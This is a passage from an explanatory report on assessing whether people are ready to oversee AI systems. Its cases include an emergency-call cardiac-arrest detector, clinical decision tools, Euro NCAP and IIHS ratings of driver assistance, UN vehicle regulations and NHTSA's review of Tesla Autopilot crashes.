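The conflict between dispatchers' autonomy and patients' safety is harder to resolve. If dispatchers had to follow every alert, they would recognise more cardiac arrests but could not act on what they know about a call. If they can ignore alerts, some patients will die after a dispatcher dismisses a correct warning. The assessment describes both options without recommending either.

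#### What the team recommended

The paper gives five preliminary recommendations:

- Show dispatchers which parts of a call led to an alert.
- Make the training data more representative, or tell dispatchers when the system is unreliable.
- Involve potential patients and callers in redesigning the system.
- Study how the dispatchers' questions affect the system's accuracy.
- Ask the authorities whether the system needs certification as a medical device.

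None of the five recommendations directly calls for more training, although Blomberg and colleagues' main regret about the staff's preparation was that there had not been more of it. The first recommendation is meant to help dispatchers spot the system's errors, but it may not work well because they would have to read an explanation within seconds while talking to a frightened caller. Supporting material can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the study of physicians using CORA showed.

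The assessment nevertheless found problems that accuracy figures had not revealed. In one workshop, the team learned that the system, which had an overall sensitivity of 85%, missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish, had a strong dialect, or were not with the patient. Some dispatchers speak English or German, so they can help callers whom the system fails. The team also learned that the system was not certified as a medical device. The emergency service had put it into use in autumn 2020, after the trial ended but before its results appeared.

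Showing that an assessment like this prevents harm is much harder. Someone would have to establish which recommendations the service adopted, then compare what happened to patients with and without those changes. The 2021 paper describes an assessment still in progress, in which the team had yet to check the developers' claims. Zicari and colleagues also note that they cannot guarantee an organisation will follow their advice. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) states that Z-Inspection has led to better alignment with ethical principles and more trust among stakeholders, though more trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it. Its source for the claim is a 2022 publication by Zicari, who helped develop the method.

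#### The same kind of system in Wales

A later project adapted an AI platform from the company Corti, probably the same system, for the Welsh ambulance service. The platform had been piloted in Copenhagen. The project team used interviews and observations to study the work around the tool, including the staff, their tasks, the organisation and the physical surroundings.

Such studies are uncommon. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviews 22 projects on the safety of AI and robots, all from one research programme. Only the Welsh project used a method for understanding the wider work system. Many of the others consulted stakeholders, but Preston and colleagues argue that asking people what they need from an algorithm doesn't show how it will fit into their work.

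### Assessing a tool before anyone uses it

Z-Inspection can also start while developers are still designing a tool. The group did this with software that helps dermatologists understand why an AI classifies a skin lesion as malignant. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer example from Seoul National University, a tool called XPRS that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. A genetic risk score adds up the small effects of many gene variants, and XPRS shows how much each gene or variant contributed.

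Developers can change a design more cheaply at this stage than after launch. The Copenhagen team could only recommend changes to a system that dispatchers were already using. But it had a trial that showed how dispatchers reacted to alerts, while a team assessing an early design has to imagine how clinicians will react.

Scenarios can reveal problems with a technically correct explanation. Beuthan and colleagues cite a review finding that genetic scores alone are consistently weak predictors, partly because they ignore lifestyle and environment. A doctor might show a patient exactly which genes raised the score, and both might then trust the score more than it deserves. A test of whether XPRS calculates each gene's contribution correctly would not detect that misplaced trust.

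The team also added a human rights assessment using HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method. Z-Inspection, like the EU guidelines, does not cover the law in detail, so the team separately examined Korean rules on data protection, medical devices and AI.

### Cost, access and conflicts of interest

According to Vetter and colleagues, Z-Inspection participants either take part as research or volunteer their time, and neither they nor the initiative receive money from the organisations they assess. This removes one conflict of interest, but it also hides the cost of an assessment. A hospital that wanted the same assessment for each of its AI tools could not count on 30 unpaid experts every time.

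Access to the system is another difficulty. Owners may ask the team to sign non-disclosure agreements or limit what it publishes, so Vetter and colleagues advise settling this at the start. In Copenhagen, the team signed no such agreement with the vendor and left the vendor out of the analysis to avoid a conflict of interest. As a result, the team could not inspect the model or test it independently. It could only repeat the trial's calculations on anonymised data, and these confirmed the published results.

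The assessments are also not fully independent. Vetter and colleagues describe all their cases as self-assessments, carried out together with the people responsible for developing or using the system. Blomberg and Christensen led the Danish trial and also co-wrote its assessment. Several people who co-wrote the XPRS assessment, including Zicari, work at the graduate school that developed the tool.

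Involving the owners helps because they know how the system works in practice, and hostile auditors might never have learned about the buses and chairs. But an organisation that volunteers for an assessment is probably more open to criticism than most, and its staff have reasons to describe their work favourably. A hospital could keep the owners as witnesses and let people without ties to the project write the findings.

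Vetter and colleagues also found that general checklists fit specific tools poorly. Many of ALTAI's technical questions concern cyberattacks, for instance, but the devices they assessed were not connected to the internet. They still consider the checklist a good starting point for finding areas that need attention.

### The trustSense hospital pilot

A questionnaire is much cheaper than a team of experts. Kioskli and colleagues tried trustSense at a mid-sized European healthcare provider, which they do not name for contractual reasons. The provider used an AI tool to support diagnosis. Two teams took part:

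| Team | Score out of 5 | Stronger areas | Weaker areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff who develop and maintain the AI | 3.9 | Technical proficiency, following policy, sharing knowledge | Resilience, openness to interventions |
| Cybersecurity staff | 3.5 | Threat awareness, problem-solving | Motivation and commitment |

Kioskli and colleagues link the technical team's weak areas to a lack of practice with contingency plans, and the cybersecurity team's low motivation to fatigue from its workload. Managers responded with resilience workshops and mentoring between teams. Three months later, the teams rated themselves 0.3 to 0.4 points higher in the areas that had been weak.

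The pilot shows that managers can use the results to decide what to work on. But the workshops and mentoring they chose did not fully match the diagnosis, because neither reduces workload.

No clinicians took part, so the scores do not measure whether the people who read the tool's answers can spot its errors. Even so, both teams would presumably have qualified for AI_TAF's one-level risk reduction before the workshops began.

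#### Why the gains do not show lower risk

The improvement could have occurred even if the workshops had no effect. Managers focused on the areas with the lowest scores, and a score can be low partly by chance. If a team is equally good in all thirteen areas, but its ratings typically vary by about 0.2 points from one occasion to the next, its lowest score will be about 0.33 points too low on average. That score will tend to rise by about the same amount when the team answers again, even without training. The reported gains are about this size, though nobody has published how much trustSense scores vary.

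Other explanations are possible. Staff who had just attended a workshop on resilience may have given the answer they knew their managers hoped for. The workload may have eased, or different people may have answered the second time, which is hard to check because the tool is anonymous. The article doesn't report how many people took part.

A control group would have helped with some of these problems. If a similar team had answered twice without any workshops, the researchers could have subtracted its change from the workshop team's. This would have accounted for changes that affected everyone at the provider and, if the weak areas were chosen the same way for both teams, for the chance effect.

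Even if staff self-ratings improved in a controlled study, that would not show that patients were safer. The researchers would also need to measure an outcome that does not depend on self-ratings, such as how quickly a team restores the diagnostic tool in an unannounced drill.

### A rights assessment with measurements

Another approach is to measure what staff do while they use a system. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk systems. ISO/IEC 42005 is a voluntary international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. De Santis and Esposito's *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems* (2025) combined the two and linked each requirement to something an organisation can measure.

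The measure of human oversight is the median time between the system showing a recommendation and a clinician recording a response. The measure of transparency is the share of recommendations that come with an adequate explanation. Another measure is how long the organisation takes to react when the model's performance drifts.

They applied this to an anonymised system that supports clinical decisions and reported both technical and staff findings:

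- The system was available as often as expected, but coped poorly with missing data and recovered poorly from errors.
- It explained common recommendations well and unusual ones less well, although clinicians need explanations most for the unusual ones.
- When the researchers simulated a very busy period, clinicians took longer to respond than the accepted limit.
- Clinicians could ignore a recommendation but had no way to record that they had done so or why.

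The assessment rated the remaining risks "acceptable with conditions" and allowed use to continue at pilot sites. The conditions included a log of overrides, monitoring for drift and unfairness, and clear rules for returning to an earlier version of the model. Internal reviews would follow every three months and external audits every six.

An accuracy test would have missed the last two findings. The slow responses matter for readiness because a clinician who can recognise a wrong recommendation may still do so too late on a busy ward. Without the missing log, the hospital cannot work out how often clinicians overrule correct advice.

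The evidence for these findings is limited. De Santis and Esposito do not publish the response times, the accepted limit or any other measured values, so readers cannot judge how serious the delays were. The main text describes a system that detects when patients with chronic conditions are getting worse, while the appendix describes one that predicts diabetes in healthy people. The clause numbers the paper gives for ISO/IEC 42005 also seem to belong to ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard for managing AI, so an organisation should check them before using the method in an audit.

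Response time alone is also a risky measure of oversight. A clinician who accepts every recommendation at once would score better than one who stops to examine a doubtful case. The hospital could guard against this by inserting a few test cases with known errors and measuring both the speed and accuracy of clinicians' responses.

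## Assessments of driver assistance and self-driving vehicles

The person who has to respond to a problem in a moving car may have only seconds, and who that person is depends on how much of the driving the system does. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | What the system does | Who has to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly at most | A driver who does all the driving |
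| 1 | Controls either speed or steering | A driver who does the rest |
| 2 | Controls both speed and steering | A driver who watches the road and supervises the system throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving under certain conditions | A backup driver who takes over on request |
| 4 | As Level 3, and can also reach a safe state without help | Nobody in the car, but possibly remote staff |
| 5 | As Level 4, under all conditions | As Level 4 |

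The "certain conditions" are the system's *operational design domain*, which sets out the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it is designed for. The levels describe individual features, not whole cars. A car might steer itself on the motorway at Level 2 and park itself at Level 4, so the same person can be both a supervisor and a passenger during one trip.

Level 3 places the most awkward demands on people. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), point out that a backup driver may in theory read or work, but in practice must pay almost constant attention because some failures require them to react without any request from the car. They call Level 3 a perhaps necessary but undesirable step towards higher levels.

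In a technical report on drivers of automated vehicles, the international standards organisation ISO (2018) uses "readiness/availability" for the driver state that predicts how well a driver will intervene. This is readiness in the individual sense. It can change within minutes, so a driver who has passed every test may still be unready, for example because they are asleep.

When a vehicle has no driver, its safety depends more on other people. Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect one operator to supervise several vehicles from a control centre, so the operator's workload would affect safety. For example, if an operator covered 20 cars and each needed two minutes of help an hour, the operator would be busy for 40 minutes of every hour, and a car that needed help would often have to wait.

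Passengers choose the destination and may want to stop at once, but there is no clear procedure for this yet. Pedestrians also influence the car, which brakes or steers when they step out. If they know it will always stop, they may cross whenever they like and hold up traffic. An expert group advising the Commission wanted vehicles to adapt to vulnerable road users, not the other way round, so an assessor should be wary of any safety argument that relies on pedestrians learning new habits.

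### ALTAI applied to whole vehicles

Fernández Llorca and Gómez examined what each criterion in ALTAI, the EU expert group's self-assessment list, means for automated vehicles. They assessed the vehicle as a whole because they thought this was the best way to cover all the criteria. The alternative was to assess each part of the driving software separately, from locating the car to planning its path.

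The next table summarises their reading of the seven requirements and the gaps they found.

| Requirement | What it means for a vehicle | State of the field in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People inside and outside can understand the vehicle and influence it appropriately | Researchers had studied communication with drivers for years, but communication with people outside was much less mature |
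| Robustness and safety | The vehicle resists attacks, handles faults and reaches a safe state when something fails | Test procedures had advanced, but they lacked realistic human behaviour |
| Privacy | Cameras record passers-by, who cannot practically give consent | Anonymisation still had to preserve details the vehicle needs, such as what a pedestrian is about to do |
| Transparency | Investigators can trace decisions, and users get explanations | Tracing was already hard in ordinary cars, and tracing machine learning components was an open research question |
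| Fairness | All road users get the same level of safety | Researchers still had to establish whether detection works equally well across age, sex and skin tone |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Effects on energy use, jobs and traffic are acceptable | Forecasts rested on uncertain assumptions |
| Accountability | Independent auditors can examine the vehicle, and victims can claim compensation | Few people had the expertise to audit such systems |

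The two researchers also rated how urgent each criterion is. They used qualitative judgement based on published work, so the ratings help to set research priorities but do not measure the risk of any particular car. In *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a JRC policy brief based on the study, the same researchers proposed building the requirements into the EU's vehicle approval procedures.

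Fernández Llorca and Gómez rated technological readiness separately. They placed driving automation Levels 1 and 2 at the top of the nine-step technology readiness level (TRL) scale, Level 3 between 5 and 9, Level 4 between 4 and 7, and Level 5 between 1 and 4. Driverless taxis have since entered commercial service, so the Level 4 rating is out of date.

#### Agency and oversight

*Agency* here is the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. Fernández Llorca and Gómez link it to two opposite problems: people who feel they have too little control may refuse to use a system that would help them, and drivers who rely on the system too much may disengage and then struggle when they have to take over. The vehicle's displays and controls should therefore give people a sense of control that matches their real role.

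A driver's sense of control is hard to assess because it can differ a lot from how much control the driver has. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, and a driver can report feeling in control while having little influence over the car.

Oversight depends on the car monitoring the driver and the driver understanding the car. Up to Level 3, the car should detect whether the driver's hands are off the wheel, their eyes are off the road or their attention has wandered. The driver needs to know what the system is doing and how reliable it is at that moment. A detailed display of detected objects and planned movements can help the driver understand the car, but it may be useless when they have to take over urgently. In an urgent takeover, a simple colour or number showing the system's confidence may work better.

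Fernández Llorca and Gómez also consider minimum training standards reasonable for drivers of automated vehicles, though probably less demanding than those for pilots. They would update the training whenever new software substantially changes how drivers supervise the car. Otherwise, an owner who learned the system at the dealership might find the car behaving differently after an overnight update.

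The most important finding for readiness is that procedures for approving automated driving lacked scenarios for assessing human agency and oversight, even though they combined simulation, test tracks and public roads. A car could therefore pass without anyone checking whether ordinary drivers can supervise it.

### ALTAI tried on a braking function

A supplier that makes one function for a car can use far fewer of ALTAI's questions. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) tried the list on SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes for pedestrians. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if there is one.

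Two students drafted the answers, two researchers refined them with attention to ethics, and four engineers from industry reviewed the result. They answered on behalf of an invented supplier, "Company X", and rejected these groups of questions as not applicable:

| Subject of the questions | Why they did not apply |
|---|---|
| Confusion about whether the user is dealing with a human or an AI; attachment and addiction | The driver interacts with the car as a whole, and SMIRK offers no social interaction |
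| Telling users about the system's purpose and limits | The carmaker does this |
| Accessibility for people with special needs | The carmaker designs the displays and controls |
| Environment, work, society and democracy | These issues are too broad for the supplier of one function |
| Ways for people to seek redress | The driver remains responsible |

Other questions applied but added little. Most accountability questions repeated those on safety or transparency, and a security certificate would already cover several questions about attacks. One question asked for a definition of fairness without suggesting any.

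Borg and colleagues recommend separate versions of the list for different stages of development and for particular industries, and a clearer structure without the repetition. These changes are sensible, but they would not settle who answers the questions about drivers. If the supplier marks them "not applicable" and the carmaker never assesses SMIRK separately, nobody answers them. Borg and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and say that suppliers and carmakers must tackle overreliance together.

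ALTAI also includes a question about whether people have been trained to exercise oversight. Company X responds by training its own developers, since SMIRK makes decisions without the driver's approval and provides no way to abort them. This training may help the developers find faults later, but it does not help the driver.

In SMIRK's safety argument, the team decided that braking for a pedestrian who isn't there is a worse hazard than missing a real one, because a human driver can brake if SMIRK fails. This is reasonable if the driver is watching the road. But a driver who has come to rely on automatic braking may not be, and missing a pedestrian could then become the worse hazard.

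SMIRK also has a "safety cage", which rejects camera images that differ too much from the training data and asks the driver to take over. The system examines an image only when a collision is less than four seconds away, so the driver would have less than four seconds to understand the request and act. Borg and colleagues do not test whether drivers can respond in that time.

SMIRK's level of automation is uncertain. Borg and colleagues place it at Level 2 and describe the human as "on the loop", meaning that the person monitors a system that acts by itself. Fernández Llorca and Gómez use that term for Level 3 and describe Level 2 drivers as "in the loop". Under the SAE definitions, a function that only brakes in emergencies is a Level 0 active safety system, because it does not control the car continuously. An assessor should therefore describe what the driver has to do rather than rely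 on a level or label alone.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK could comply with ALTAI, largely through existing safety and security standards. But Company X is fictional, as are its audits, training courses and data protection officer. The exercise is good evidence of which questions a supplier can use, but little evidence of whether a real supplier would do what its answers describe.

### Restricting where and when a system operates

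An assessor can also reduce risk by limiting the situations in which people use a system. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, build a method on this idea and propose it for high-risk AI in general. It takes two concepts from automated driving:

- The **operational design domain** describes the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.
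- **Behaviour competencies** describe what it must be able to do in those conditions, such as yielding to a pedestrian or slowing down for a vehicle that cuts in.

Stettinger and colleagues use both to estimate *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the developers have applied their safety measures. They divide the work into seven connected goals: setting restrictions on use, identifying cases in which the system does not function properly, collecting scenarios and data for tests, choosing metrics, building the argument that the system is trustworthy, applying the method throughout the system's life, and giving human factors enough attention.

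A hypothetical example shows why restrictions help. Suppose a car drives itself for 900 hours a year in dry weather and 100 hours in heavy rain. If it makes one dangerous mistake per 1,000 hours in dry weather and one per 20 hours in heavy rain, it makes 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 a year. If the maker excludes heavy rain from the operational design domain, the total falls to 0.9.

The restriction leaves the 100 most difficult hours to a human driver. It lowers the overall risk only if someone notices when the rain becomes too heavy and the driver is ready to take over. An assessment that counted only what happens inside the domain would miss crashes during the handover.

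The usual descriptions of an operational design domain also leave out the driver. A car can be on the right road, in the right weather and at the right speed while its driver is asleep. The maker of a Level 2 or 3 system could add conditions about the driver, for instance that the system works only while a camera can confirm that the driver is awake. A hospital could similarly restrict its scan reader to scans from tested machines, and to times when a clinician trained on the tool is on duty.

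The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are based on only some of ALTAI's seven requirements, as the JRC brief notes. Stettinger and colleagues overstate the link when they present all seven as requirements the Act would impose. The link is weaker still for cars, because Articles 9, 14 and 26 of the final Act do not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

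### Readiness levels for automated driving

In *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, Steelman and Handley (2022) apply the nine human readiness levels to automated driving and give examples of how developers could evaluate such systems. They group the levels into three phases: basic research and development (levels 1–3), technology demonstrations (4–6), and full-scale testing, production and deployment (7–9).

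For a Level 3 car that hands control back to its driver, the evaluation could proceed like this:

- **Levels 1–3.** The developers study how people regain awareness of traffic after doing something else. They then set a requirement, such as how much warning drivers need.
- **Levels 4–6.** They compare different warnings on a simple mock-up, then let drivers try a prototype in an increasingly realistic simulator.
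- **Levels 7–9.** Representative drivers use the final system on real roads. After launch, the maker keeps monitoring how drivers and cars perform.

(This example is an illustration of the phases, not one from the primer.)

The same car would need different tests if it never handed control back to a driver. The developers would have to test it with remote operators, passengers and pedestrians, and they could infer little about those groups from a good result with drivers. "Representative users" therefore has to include everyone whose actions the safety argument depends on.

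Steelman and Handley justify the scale partly by noting that human error is implicated in 60–90% of incidents and accidents in a range of fields. However, a driver's error may be the last in a series of events that began with a confusing display.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society wants US regulators to use its scale, and its policy statement recommended that manufacturers rate automated vehicles' readiness for human use on it and report the result (HFES, 2022). Manufacturers would provide a safety self-assessment before introducing the technology on public roads, and approval would depend on a review of it. This would give human readiness a formal role, which it lacked in the test procedures the JRC study examined. Regulators would still have to decide how well drivers must perform when they take over from the automation.

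### Euro NCAP's balance between car and driver

The car safety programme Euro NCAP has assessed assisted driving systems since 2018 and publishes their grades separately from its star ratings. The grades cover motorway and interurban systems at Level 2, where the driver remains fully responsible.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) sets out three scores of up to 100 points each:

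- **Vehicle Assistance** covers how well the car controls its speed (25 points), responds to other road users and road features (45) and steers (30).
- **Driver Engagement** covers how well the car and its maker keep the driver informed and involved.
- **Safety Backup** covers what happens if a sensor fails, the driver falls asleep or stops responding, or a collision is imminent.

Euro NCAP first reduces the Vehicle Assistance and Driver Engagement scores to one, called Assistance Competence:

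Assistance Competence = the lower of Vehicle Assistance and Driver Engagement

It then adds the Safety Backup score, for a total of up to 200 points. A car needs 160 points for Very Good, 140 for Good, 120 for Moderate and 100 for Entry.

#### How a car earns points for driver engagement

Driver Engagement has four parts, each worth 25 points.

*Consumer information* includes up to 10 points for the system's name. A name with "assist" earns all 10, a neutral name earns 5, and a name that suggests automation, such as one with "auto" or "pilot", earns none. The other consumer information points depend on the advertising, a quick start guide and the handbook.

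*System status* covers whether the driver can always see what the system is doing, and whether a sound or vibration alerts them when the system reduces its help.

*Driver monitoring* is worth up to 20 points, given for detecting long distractions, repeated short glances away and phone use, and for responding with a warning or intervention. A car can earn a bonus within those 20 points if it locks the driver out of assisted mode for the rest of the journey after about three distractions in half an hour. Another 5 points are for detecting whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, but a system that only measures force on the steering wheel does not qualify.

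*Driving collaboration* tests how steering assistance responds when the driver steers around something. At 72 km/h, the laboratory moves the car sideways within its lane, as if to avoid a pothole, and measures how much harder this is with the assistance on. The assistance must also keep working throughout the manoeuvre, because drivers might learn to correct the car less often if doing so always switched the assistance off.

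The protocol requires driver monitoring to be working before the driver can use assisted mode. The system must not start if something blocks the camera, and it must switch off within 10 seconds if the monitoring fails on the road.

The protocol also lets a car in assisted mode wait longer before it warns a distracted driver, for example 4.5 seconds instead of 3, as long as it keeps the normal timing in at least some critical situations, such as complex traffic. This may prevent annoying warnings on an empty motorway, but it also gives a driver more time to look away while the system is steering.

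#### A strong system with weak engagement

The Tesla Model S illustrates the rule's effect. In Euro NCAP's June 2025 results sheet, *Tesla Model S Autopilot*, the car scored 96.1 for Vehicle Assistance. It avoided a collision in every cruise control test and stayed in its lane at every test speed. Its Safety Backup scores total 94.8.

The car scored only 30.9 for Driver Engagement: 10.0 for consumer information, 14.9 for system status, 5.0 for driver monitoring and 1.0 for driving collaboration. Euro NCAP considered the name "Autopilot" inappropriate. The car had an internal camera but did not use it to monitor the driver, and the system resisted the driver's steering and then switched off.

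The next table compares the actual rule with two alternatives, using the thresholds above.

| How the two scores combine | Assistance Competence | Total with Safety Backup | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count Vehicle Assistance only | 96.1 | 190.9 | Very Good |
| Take the average | 63.5 | 158.3 | Good |
| **Take the lower score (actual rule)** | **30.9** | **125.7** | **Moderate** |

Each extra point for Driver Engagement would have raised the car's Assistance Competence by a full point, but better steering or braking assistance could not have raised it at all. By contrast, Euro NCAP gave the Porsche Macan 85% for Assistance Competence and 92% for Safety Backup, and graded it Very Good (*Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, 2025).

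Tesla already had this problem in 2020, when the Model 3 scored 36 for Driver Engagement despite outstanding results on the other two scores, according to Motoring Research's *Euro NCAP launches new Assisted Driving rating*. A low grade evidently does not force a manufacturer to change its design.

#### The same weakness in AI_TAF

AI_TAF treats weak human readiness very differently. It rates a team rather than a car's design, so a direct comparison needs some assumptions. Suppose an assessor rated the risk that a distracted driver misses a hazard as High, and used the Driver Engagement score, divided into five equal levels, in place of tAIP. A score of 30.9 would fall into the second-lowest level, Medium. The risk would then drop from High to Medium, because AI_TAF lowers risk by one level for any team rated Medium or above.

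If the score were 19, the risk would rise to Very High, but improving it from 21 to 100 would not change the risk. Under Euro NCAP's rule, the Model S could keep gaining until its engagement score reached 96.1, which is its assistance score. The rule also prevents the car's technical strengths from making up for weak engagement within Assistance Competence.

The rule of taking the lower of two scores makes sense only if 60 points on one scale mean roughly the same as 60 on the other. Euro NCAP chose the tests and points for each scale, and nothing guarantees that the scales are comparable.

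Adding the Safety Backup score at the end also lets it partly compensate for a low score elsewhere. A car with no points for Driver Engagement and a perfect Safety Backup score would have 100 points, enough for an Entry grade. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* acknowledges that unbalanced cars with a good safety backup can be graded Moderate. There is a case for this, because a car that stops safely when its driver passes out may save lives. But a buyer who sees only "Moderate" can't tell an average system from an excellent one that encourages its driver to stop paying attention.

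Another problem is that a maker can earn the points for consumer information without changing how the car monitors or works with its driver. If Tesla had earned all 25 of them through a new name, better advertising and clearer instructions, Driver Engagement would have been 45.9 and the total 140.7, just enough for Good if Euro NCAP adds the unrounded scores. A misleading name may well affect how people drive, but correcting one is probably not worth more than the 5.0 points the car earned for driver monitoring.

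Euro NCAP has since linked the grade to its better-known star rating. Under the 2026 protocol, a car with assisted driving must earn at least half the points for driver monitoring and half for driving collaboration. Otherwise it gets no points for driver monitoring in the star rating. The two minimums are separate, so a high score for the handbook cannot make up for a low score for monitoring. With its 2025 scores, the Model S would have missed both.

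The score still describes the car and what comes with it. Laboratories check whether driver monitoring detects and responds to distraction as the manufacturer claims, but not whether ordinary owners stay attentive after months of use. Measuring that would require driving records or long-term studies.

### The American rating of safeguards

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, rates only the safeguards against misuse of Level 2 driver assistance systems. It does not rate the quality of the assistance itself, so excellent steering cannot raise a system's rating or hide weak safeguards.

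A good system under the IIHS criteria:

- monitors both where the driver is looking and whether their hands are ready to steer
- warns an inattentive driver in several ways, with quickly increasing urgency
- slows the car, calls for help and stays off for the rest of the trip if the driver does not respond
- requires the driver to start or confirm each lane change
- does not resume driving by itself after a long stop, or when the driver is looking away
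- lets the driver share the steering without switching off
- does not work if the driver is unbelted or has turned off automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention

In the first ratings, from March 2024, IIHS tested 14 systems and rated one acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor, including both Tesla systems. At least one system did well in each category, so the safeguards were technically possible, but manufacturers had not combined them.

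IIHS and Euro NCAP agree on much of what a safe design needs, and both found Tesla's safeguards weak. Their findings are only partly independent, because the two organisations look for similar features. When IIHS introduced its ratings, it said there was little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The ratings also cannot show whether cars with better safeguards crash less often.

### What UN vehicle rules require of people

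Unlike ratings, which inform buyers, type-approval rules decide whether a manufacturer may sell a system. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, writes rules that the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries apply. The United States does not use this approval system. As of December 2026, the UN rules differ depending on who has to be ready.

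UN Regulation No. 171 has covered Level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise, since September 2024. The driver stays responsible at all times. The system must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn them if they look away for more than about five seconds. If the driver ignores increasingly urgent warnings, the system must bring the car to a stop. If the driver repeatedly fails to engage, the system must block further use for the rest of the trip. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits and must not describe it in a way that misleads customers. Later amendments allow more automation on motorways, including lane changes that the system starts itself.

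These requirements overlap with the Euro NCAP and IIHS criteria but set only a minimum, so a car that meets the requirements can still receive a poor rating.

Since January 2021, UN Regulation No. 157 has covered Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which require the driver to take over on request. These systems may operate on motorways and similar roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and since 2023 at up to 130 km/h. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car must regularly confirm that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head or body movements.

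When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. A recorder stores when the system was on and when it issued a request, so that investigators can establish whether the driver or the system was supposed to be driving.

The availability check is better at detecting a sleeping driver than a distracted one, because someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head. The car can confirm that this person is awake, but not that they will understand the traffic within 10 seconds. ISO's stricter definition requires a driver state that predicts how well the person will intervene. Takeover experiments can test this, and the one with virtual reality training suggests that preparation affects how well drivers intervene.

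No general UN regulation for vehicles that drive themselves is in force yet. The UN forum on vehicle regulations planned to vote on one in June 2026, and a new UN regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after adoption. The preparatory work calls for manufacturers to have a safety management system, a structured safety argument, tests and monitoring after launch. Safe interaction with users is one of its main safety requirements, alongside driving safely and handling failures. Until the regulation applies, national and EU rules set what remote operators must be able to do.

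None of these regulations requires a driver to take a course or pass a test on the system in their car. UN regulations cover the vehicles, and countries control driving licences separately. Aviation has a similar division, but a pilot has to qualify on a particular type of aircraft. An ordinary driving licence generally lets someone use a Level 3 car they have never driven before.

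## What records of systems in use show

Ratings and approval tests examine a car before its owner gets used to it. Crash investigations and studies of everyday use can show what happens afterwards, including whether drivers and clinicians stay ready to catch a system's mistakes.

### Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on during or shortly before the crash. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it throughout. The next table shows how NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes.

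| What NHTSA concluded | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have switched off the steering assistance by accident | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
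| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| The cause was unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The total of 956 overstates the problem, because NHTSA excluded 377 of the crashes from its analysis as unclear, unrelated or another vehicle's fault.

The frontal crashes provide the best evidence about drivers. In 109 of them, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of these crashes (54%) and for at least 10 seconds in 19. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in 5 seconds. NHTSA also had records of how drivers reacted in 135 crashes, and in 82% of these the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

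These drivers had passed Autopilot's attention checks, a measure of readiness, but still hit things they had plenty of time to see.

In the accidental override crashes, drivers turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the steering assistance, apparently without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA studied 55 of these cases in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed within 5 seconds of the override. NHTSA mainly blames drivers' disengagement combined with the design. Checking where drivers are looking would not show whether they know which functions are on.

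Crash records cannot show how common inattention is, because they leave out drivers who look up in time and brake. NHTSA also gives no equivalent figures for Teslas driven without Autopilot, and inattentive people crash ordinary cars too. But NHTSA did compare Autopilot with other Level 2 systems, and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak driver engagement measures with a system that drivers could use very freely. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

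Euro NCAP caught this problem in an assessment of readiness, giving the Model 3 a low driver engagement score three years before Tesla recalled its cars over the issue. A maturity score for the engineers who built Autopilot might not have revealed it, since a skilled and well-organised team can still choose a poor way to monitor drivers.

#### Whether the recall worked

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. It acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and committed to improving them.

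Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was enough. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes involving cars that had received the remedy and mentions concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner turned it on, and drivers could easily turn it off.

Twenty crashes are too few to show that the recall failed, particularly without the number of miles driven. A clearer problem is that the remedy is optional, so an AI_TAF assessor who counts the controls in place could give full credit for one that many drivers have switched off.

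### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

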